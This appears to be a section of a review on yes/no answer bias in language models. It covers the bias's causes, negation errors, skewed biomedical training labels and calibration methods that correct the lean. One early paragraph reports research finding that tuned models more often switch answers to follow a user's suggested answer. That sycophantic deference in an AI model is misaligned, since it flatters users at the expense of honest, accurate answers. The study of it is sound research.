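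A model's lean can also be so strong that tuning barely affects it. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), a base OLMo model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, and its tuned version answered "yes" to only 66. The 8-billion-parameter base Llama answered "yes" to 65% of the questions, and the 70-billion version to 70%. Political questions have no answer key, so those two percentages don't prove a bias, but a model that gives the same answer to every question is clearly not responding to their content.

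These comparisons give little support to the idea that tuning makes models say "yes" by teaching them to please people. That idea has better support as an explanation for why models follow hints in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested seven kinds of hint, including a suggested answer. Base models almost never changed their answers to follow a hint. Tuned models did so more often, and tuning made the corresponding internal signal three to five times stronger. Tuning could therefore weaken a model's general preference for "yes" while making it more likely to say "yes" when the user suggests that answer.

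### Why studies disagree about size and age

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones. Other comparisons don't show this pattern. In Song and colleagues' study, when the models lacked relevant knowledge, GPT-4o leaned less than two of the three small models but more than the third, Mistral 7B. In Huang's moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly toward the word "no", while GPT-5.4-mini hardly leaned toward it.

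The link between size and lean was also uneven in models that read images. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *First Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Flowchart Comprehension for Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked such models whether statements about flowcharts were correct. Most leaned heavily towards one answer, and one model with 7 billion parameters called every statement correct. Only four models gave a balance of answers within 15% of the true balance: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, and two open models with 13 and 34 billion parameters. Another open model with 34 billion parameters fell outside that range.

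Studies disagree partly because they test different ranges of model sizes. Hasan and colleagues found the steepest declines at small sizes, between 1 and 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3 and between the two smallest models in Gemma 4. A study that begins at 7 or 8 billion parameters would miss them. Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret because training data, tuning and size all differ.

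Whether the lean appears to change also depends on the measure. *RBCorr* measures the size of a lean but not its direction, so a family that moved from a strong lean towards "yes" to a weak lean towards "no" would only look more balanced. Huang's word term separates the pull towards a word from other tendencies, so it can be large in a model whose recall gap is small for other reasons. The task can change the result too, because a model relies less on a default answer when it can answer the questions correctly. If a test is easy for the larger models and hard for the smaller ones, the bias will appear to fall with size.

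On medical questions, newer models leaned less towards "yes" in two of the studies described earlier. Moëll and colleagues report this trend for the Swedish version of PubMedQA, and on questions from Cochrane reviews, GPT-5 had almost no lean while GPT-4o-mini had a clear one. Neither study shows whether size, better training data or a different tuning method caused the change, because companies rarely publish these details.

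### Possible causes in the training text

A base model learns which words tend to follow others, so it might favour "yes" because "yes" follows questions more often than "no" in its training text. This is conjecture, since none of these studies counted the two answers in a model's training text. To test a related prediction, Bhatt and Ivanova measured each model's preference for "Yes" or "No" without a question, then subtracted that preference from its answers. If a general preference for one word caused the lean, this should have removed the lean. Instead, the subtraction reversed the average lean in three of four conditions and removed only 56% of it in the fourth.

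A word's overall frequency therefore can't fully explain the lean. It would also give a model the same lean on every set of questions, but whole model families leaned one way on some sets and the other way on others. Frequency could still explain the lean if a model learns that "yes" is common after one kind of question and "no" after another. This would fit the contrast between biomedical titles and general-knowledge questions in Song and colleagues' results, but testing it would require counting the answers to each kind of question in the training data.

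Bhatt and Ivanova use the same results to suggest that the human yes bias comes mainly from social pressure. If it came from language alone, models trained on human text should share it, but they do not do so consistently. This argument depends on how well written text represents the answers people give in conversation, which the study did not examine.

More direct evidence suggests that trouble with negation begins during the first stage of training. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with versions without the negation. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities of two possible endings. Six open models chose the right ending for 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. One typical error was "An animal that cannot fly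 is a bird."

Adding the negation still moved the probabilities in the right direction for at least 95% of the pairs, though often not far enough to change the choice. The researchers found that attention heads in the later layers were raising the probability of the ending that would have been right without the negation. They call this a shortcut, because the heads connect "fly" with "bird" regardless of the rest of the sentence. When they stopped these layers from using most of the sentence, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%.

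Zhou and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its initial training to find out when the shortcut appeared. Accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. This suggests the shortcut forms long before instruction tuning, although accuracy alone can't show which heads were responsible at each point.

A similar shortcut could explain why models do badly on "Does it not follow that…?". A model that overlooked "not" would wrongly answer "yes" when the conclusion follows and "no" when it does not. This would not produce a general yes bias, because the direction of the errors would depend on the mix of questions. A model that read "Is it not correct that…?" in the everyday way, as asking whether the statement is correct, would give the same answers, and no experiment has separated the two explanations for yes/no questions.

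### Training on biomedical questions

Skewed training labels are a more plausible source of a yes bias on biomedical questions. In PubMedQA's automatically labelled set, 92.8% of the answers are "yes", so training on it rewards a model for favouring that answer. When Jin and colleagues trained BioBERT on this set and tested it on similar questions, it reached 96.5% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.85. Given the share of yes-items, these scores imply that it got about 99% of the yes-items right but only about 60% of the no-items.

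That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7 and a criterion of about −1.1. The best criterion for a test with so many "yes" answers would be about −0.9, so BioBERT had learned a lean roughly as strong as its training data justified. The same lean would be much too strong on the expert-labelled questions, where 55.2% of the answers are "yes".

Jin and colleagues then trained BioBERT further on expert-labelled items before testing it on the expert questions. They also tried a different preparation, in which an earlier version of BioBERT labelled 61,200 unlabelled questions. They selected its most confident labels so that "yes", "no" and "maybe" had the same shares as in the expert set. Comparing the two preparations gives some idea of whether the skew had a lasting effect.

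| Training before the expert-labelled items | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0.29 |
| Automatic labels, 92.8% "yes" | 66.9% | 0.46 |
| Model-generated labels in the experts' proportions | 66.1% | 0.51 |
| Both | 67.7% | 0.52 |

With the skewed labels, BioBERT had slightly higher accuracy and a lower macro F1, which is what a lingering preference for "yes" would produce. Two of the three other systems in the study showed the same pattern. But the skewed set also contains no "maybe" answers, and a model that seldom predicts "maybe" would have a lower macro F1 for that reason alone, so the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on the automatic set and on a version of it with equal numbers of "yes" and "no", then compare their recalls.

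The idea that today's chatbots picked up a yes bias from labels like these is also conjecture, because their developers seldom publish the full list of training sets. Even if the training data included PubMedQA's automatically generated questions, they would be a tiny part of the total.

Medical training can also change a model's lean without such labels. In *DocTalk*, Gohar, Mozumder and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, the general-purpose Llama 3.1 and Med42, a medical version of Llama 3, on 500 questions and answers about hospital discharge summaries. Before and after this training, they tested both models on a PubMedQA set in which 92.8% of the answers were "yes". They report the recall of "yes". The recall of "no" and the yes share can be calculated from their other scores.

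| Model | Accuracy | Recall of "yes" | Recall of "no" | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 93.1% | 93.0% | 94% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 97.7% | 98.3% | 90% | 92% |
| Med42 8B, before | 93.5% | 93.5% | 94% | 87% |
| Med42 8B, after | 94.3% | 94.2% | 95% | 88% |

Before the training, neither model had a yes bias. Both were about as accurate on questions whose correct answer was "yes" as on those whose correct answer was "no", and both said "yes" less often than it was correct. After the training, Llama was more inclined to say "yes", and its criterion had moved from about 0.04 to −0.43. Its d′ also rose, from about 3.0 to 3.4. Med42's criterion hardly changed. PubMedQA was not part of the training data, so its skewed labels can't explain the shift in Llama.

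The mix of questions makes Llama's improvement look larger than it was. On a balanced test with the same recall for each class, its accuracy would rise by less than one point, from about 93.5% to 94%, instead of by 4.6 points. Gohar and colleagues note that always answering "yes" would score 92.8%, so they use the Matthews correlation as their main measure. It rose from 0.66 to 0.84 after training, mostly because the share of Llama's "no" answers that were correct rose from about half to about 80%. The four-point loss on no-items is less certain because the paper has unfilled placeholders in place of the numbers of yes-items and no-items.

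Medical training does not always help with harder questions about evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* tested models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Those with extra medical training were less accurate than the models they were based on, and larger models were not consistently more accurate. The test has no "yes" answer, so it does not show whether medical training also changed how readily the models affirm a claim.

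## Correcting the lean

A tester who can read a model's log-probabilities can often remove a lean without retraining the model. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova do this in four steps:

1. Take a small set of questions with known answers, half of them yes-items and half no-items. This is the calibration set.
2. Average the model's log-probability for "yes" over the set, and separately its log-probability for "no".
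3. For every new question, subtract each average from the log-probability of the same answer.
4. Record the answer with the larger result.

Suppose the average log-probabilities are −0.4 for "yes" and −1.4 for "no". On a new question, the model's log-probabilities are −0.6 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no" (probabilities of about 55% and 30%), so its uncorrected answer is "yes". Subtracting the averages gives −0.2 for "yes" and +0.2 for "no". The corrected answer is "no" because the log-probability of "yes" is only 0.6 higher than that of "no" on this question, compared with 1.0 higher on average.

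The same rule works as a threshold. On the calibration set, "yes" is ahead of "no" by 1.0 on average, so the tester records "yes" only when its lead on a new question is larger than that. Here the lead is 0.6. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova split the shift between the two answers with a single term:

k = ½ × (average log-probability of "yes" − average log-probability of "no")

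With k = 0.5, subtracting k from the "yes" score and adding it to the "no" score gives −1.1 and −0.7, so the answer is again "no". The paper's text has the signs reversed, which would double the lean, but its results fit the version given here.

The calibration set needs equal numbers of yes-items and no-items because a good model should favour "yes" more on yes-items, so the mix of items shifts the threshold. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by an average of 2.0 on yes-items and 0.0 on no-items. A balanced set puts the threshold at 1.0. A set with 80% yes-items would put it at 1.6, and the correction would then turn some well-founded "yes" answers into "no".

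The correction applies the same shift to every question, so it changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. It can recover only the accuracy lost to the lean, which for Model A in the earlier example was about five points on a balanced test.

### Ways to estimate the lean

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) shows that the common correction methods all use such a threshold and differ only in how they choose it.

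| Source of the estimate | What the model reads | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Only the marker that begins a text | The lean is the same without a question |
| Content-free prompt | The usual instructions and examples, then "N/A" | "N/A" favours neither answer |
| Random words | The usual prompt, then shuffled words from the test | The shuffled words favour neither answer |
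| Unlabelled batch | Real questions from the test | The batch has about as many yes-items as no-items |
| Balanced labelled set | Real questions, half with each answer | These questions resemble the rest of the test |

The content-free prompt comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). With p₀ for the probability an answer gets after "N/A", the tester records "yes" when:

p("yes") / p₀("yes") > p("no") / p₀("no")

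The choice of filler affects the result. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the filler and 74.2% with "N/A". Averaging the estimates from "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string raised it to 79.0%.

A filler can also bias the model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Google's PaLM 2 could tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model favoured the affirmative label, probably because the two matched. Correcting for this supposed lean lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) had proposed averaging over several strings of random words from the test itself, but that also lowered accuracy on this task, to 65.6%.

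Zhou and colleagues average the model's scores over real, unlabelled questions and subtract that average from each answer's score. About ten questions are enough for a good estimate. Over 13 tests, this raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller model and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. However, the larger model lost about three points on each of two paraphrase-detection tests, perhaps partly because the two labels are not equally common in those tests. If labelled data are available, a tester can instead scale the average up or down before subtracting it, choosing the scale that works best. On one paraphrase test, this raised the smaller model's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3%.

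Two studies from 2026 disagree on how reliably these methods restore balance. Guo and Yuan gave eight labelled examples to five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, then asked the models to label new sentences with one of two words, such as "yes" or "no". In 45 settings, a model chose the same word at least 80% of the time. The content-free estimate repaired 16 of these. Subtracting the batch average restored balance in all 45 but accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about the sentences, so the balanced answers were no better than guesses.

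Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked two models whether excerpts from computer logs showed a fault. In 11 of 24 settings, a model gave one answer more than 85% of the time. The content-free correction left 10 settings this lopsided, and the batch correction left 12. A batch correction can fail because it sets the average lead of "yes" over "no" to zero, which doesn't guarantee that half the answers will be "yes". If "yes" leads by 1 on nine questions and trails by 9 on the tenth, the average lead is already zero, so the model still says "yes" nine times out of ten. The paper doesn't report the distribution of scores, so this explanation is untested. None of the eight settings in which the models received three similar past cases with their correct labels was lopsided, even without correction. Those cases added information about each excerpt, which a fixed shift can't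 do.

### Why the empty prompt overcorrected

Bhatt and Ivanova compared the empty prompt with a balanced labelled set on their 16 open models. For the labelled set, they estimated the lean on 80% of the questions and tested on the other 20%, then rotated the parts until they had tested every question. All figures in the table are relative to the uncorrected values. A change in lean of −100% removes the lean, and −150% would turn +0.40 into −0.20.

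| Questions and prompt | Lean, empty prompt | Accuracy, empty prompt | Lean, labelled set | Accuracy, labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| With context, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Standalone, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| With context, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

A model's lean varies with the kind of question and the prompt, so the lean measured after an empty prompt may differ from the lean on the test questions. If "yes" leads "no" by 2.5 after an empty prompt but by an average of only 1.0 on the test questions, subtracting 2.5 puts "yes" behind by an average of 1.5. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest applying a weaker correction. That could help in three of the four conditions, but it would worsen the undercorrection on standalone questions with two examples.

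In one of Guo and Yuan's results, the lean reversed when the prompt included examples. Without examples, the model iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" when labelling sentences "safe" or "unsafe". With four or more examples, it labelled every sentence "unsafe", although the examples were almost evenly divided between the two labels. A correction based on the lean measured without examples would have pushed its answers further towards "unsafe".

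### What RBCorr gained

For *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on ten datasets, four of them with yes/no questions. They tried calibration sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 random samples of each size, and found that using more than 100 questions added little accuracy. The correction reduced the lean of all 12 models on average, and the smaller Gemma and Llama models gained the most accuracy.

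On the short-story questions (the bAbI dataset), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B started at 59.0% and gained 28.9 points, while the instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained only 2.1. The table compares the two versions on all four yes/no datasets, using 100 calibration questions.

| Questions | Base, uncorrected | Tuned, uncorrected | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
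| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Standalone facts | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |

Before correction, the tuned version was ahead by 5 to 28 points. Afterwards it was ahead by at most three, and it was behind on two of the four datasets. For this model, most of the apparent benefit of instruction tuning on these tests came from a better-placed threshold. That may not hold for other models. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports that instruction tuning made one measure of label bias substantially worse in Llama 2, so a tester can't assume that a tuned model needs no correction.

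The labels added little here. On bAbI, the base model gained 26.5 points with the unlabelled batch, nearly as much as with the labelled set, and 11.8 with the content-free prompt. But all four datasets had equal numbers of yes and no items, so a random batch was roughly balanced without labels. The labelled set should have a larger advantage on a test where the mix of yes and no items is unknown or uneven.

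None of the four yes/no datasets was biomedical. Based on earlier research, Hasan and colleagues suggest that calibration can often remove leans like those they found in current models. It has yet to be tested for this purpose on PubMedQA or BioASQ.

### Corrections seldom transfer

A tester would save work by estimating the lean once and reusing the averages. Bhatt and Ivanova tried this by changing the dataset, the model or the prompt, one at a time. They swapped models only within a family and datasets only within a question type. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction made for the new conditions.

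| What changed | Transfers tried | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

The success rates are low partly because the definition of success is strict, and because there was often little accuracy to gain on multiple-choice questions. But the averages, which don't depend on that definition, are also poor. Corrections borrowed from another model or prompt left accuracy unchanged on average and slightly increased the measured bias. So a correction estimated on PubMedQA questions with abstracts would probably not suit the same questions without the abstracts.

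### Log-probabilities and labels

All these methods need log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude with OpenAI's programming tools, lists the log-probability field as always empty. A contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that no reasoning model since o1-preview has provided them. Another thread there, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect.

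Reasoning would be an obstacle even if the numbers were available, because when a model reasons first, the first token after the question is not its answer. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Bhatt and Ivanova mention that a tester could instead ask a closed model the same question many times and count the answers, though this may be less precise. Counting is least precise when the lean is strong. If a model says "yes" with 99.9% probability, a thousand replies will contain about one "no".

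Questions whose correct answer is "no" can also be scarce. A balanced calibration set of 100 questions needs 50 of them, but each BioASQ batch in 2025 had only five to nine. A tester could collect more from earlier years, as long as the prompt stays the same and the questions are similar.

Correcting log-probabilities after the fact also changes only the tester's record, so a person using the model still reads the uncorrected reply. Guo and Yuan tried to apply the content-free correction while three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes, generated text. This repaired only four of 96 settings, though not all 96 needed repair.

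### When a correction lowers accuracy

A correction made for balanced data can lower accuracy on a test where most answers are "yes". Model A has a recall of 0.90 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no". With a neutral criterion, both would be about 0.65. The accuracy formula then gives:

accuracy before = 0.90π + 0.30(1 − π) = 0.30 + 0.60π

accuracy after = 0.65π + 0.65(1 − π) = 0.65

| Share of yes-items (π) | Before correction | After correction |
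|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 62% (PubMedQA without "maybe") | 67% | 65% |
| 80% | 78% | 65% |

The correction leaves accuracy unchanged when about 58% of the items are yes-items (π ≈ 0.58). Above that share, it lowers accuracy even though it more than doubles the recall of "no". It would probably also lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Cochrane questions, where 61% of the answers were "yes". If "no" and "no evidence" count as one answer, a neutral criterion would raise the model's recall of that answer from 51% to about 66% but lower its accuracy from about 67% to 66%.

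Batch correction is riskier on such tests because it derives the threshold from the skewed questions. In the PubMedQA set that Gohar and colleagues used, 92.8% of the answers were "yes", and Llama 3.1 8B was right 93.1% of the time. A correction that made "yes" and "no" equally common would limit any model to 57.2% accuracy, because the model could correctly answer "yes" to at most 50% of the questions and "no" to at most 7.2%.

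*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) also moves the threshold. It assumes that all labels are equally common, and names this as its main limitation because many realistic datasets are uneven. A tester who knows the share of yes-items can move the threshold back towards "yes" by the amount that signal detection theory prescribes. A tester with labelled data can also search directly for a compromise between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across classes. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, chose a weight for each answer to improve both. Across three models and seven tasks, they report that their measure of the differences between classes fell by 27% and overall accuracy rose by 12%.

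An evaluator who applies a correction should publish the accuracy both before and after it, since users still get the uncorrected answers.

### Testing without log-probabilities

An evaluator who sees only written answers can still design the test to reveal a lean, most simply by balancing the items. PubMedQA's expert-labelled set has 552 yes-items and 338 no-items, so using all the no-items and a random 338 of the yes-items gives a balanced test of 676 questions. A model that always answers "yes" then scores 50%. If discarding questions would leave too few, the evaluator can keep them all and report recall separately for yes-items and no-items.

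Asking each question together with its opposite also helps. Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs, giving consistent answers to 70, "yes" to both versions of 25, and "no" to both versions of 5. At least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the split of 25 to 5 suggests a bias towards "yes". Because models often mishandle negated questions, the evaluator should first test the reversed wording on facts the model reliably gets right. Errors there would suggest a problem with the wording.

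To find the source of such a bias, the evaluator should also vary the order in which the answer options are printed and replace the answer words with letters. Huang recommends reporting how much the result varies across these forms. Models differ so much in their mix of biases that no standard adjustment can correct a score from a single form. An evaluator who can test only a few forms can avoid the answer words by asking for a free-text decision and classifying it separately.

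The settings also belong in the report, including the model version, the date and how much reasoning the model actually did. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low effort, used no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. The conditions in a comparison of "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" could therefore be nearly identical.

The program that reads the replies also needs checking. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, the first version of the program recognised "no" more readily than "yes", so it missed some "yes" replies and inflated the share of "no" answers in the baseline. Reading a sample of the replies recorded as "yes", "no" and invalid by hand would catch such an error.

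Finally, the evaluator should publish the whole confusion matrix, with invalid replies in their own column, next to the yes share, the base rate and the always-yes score. Patel and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of positive answers beside F1. On one of their balanced sets of log excerpts, Mistral-Small reported a fault in every excerpt when it was given no examples. Any program that always reports a fault would get the same F1 of 0.67 on that set, which could be mistaken for moderate skill if the share of positive answers were left out.
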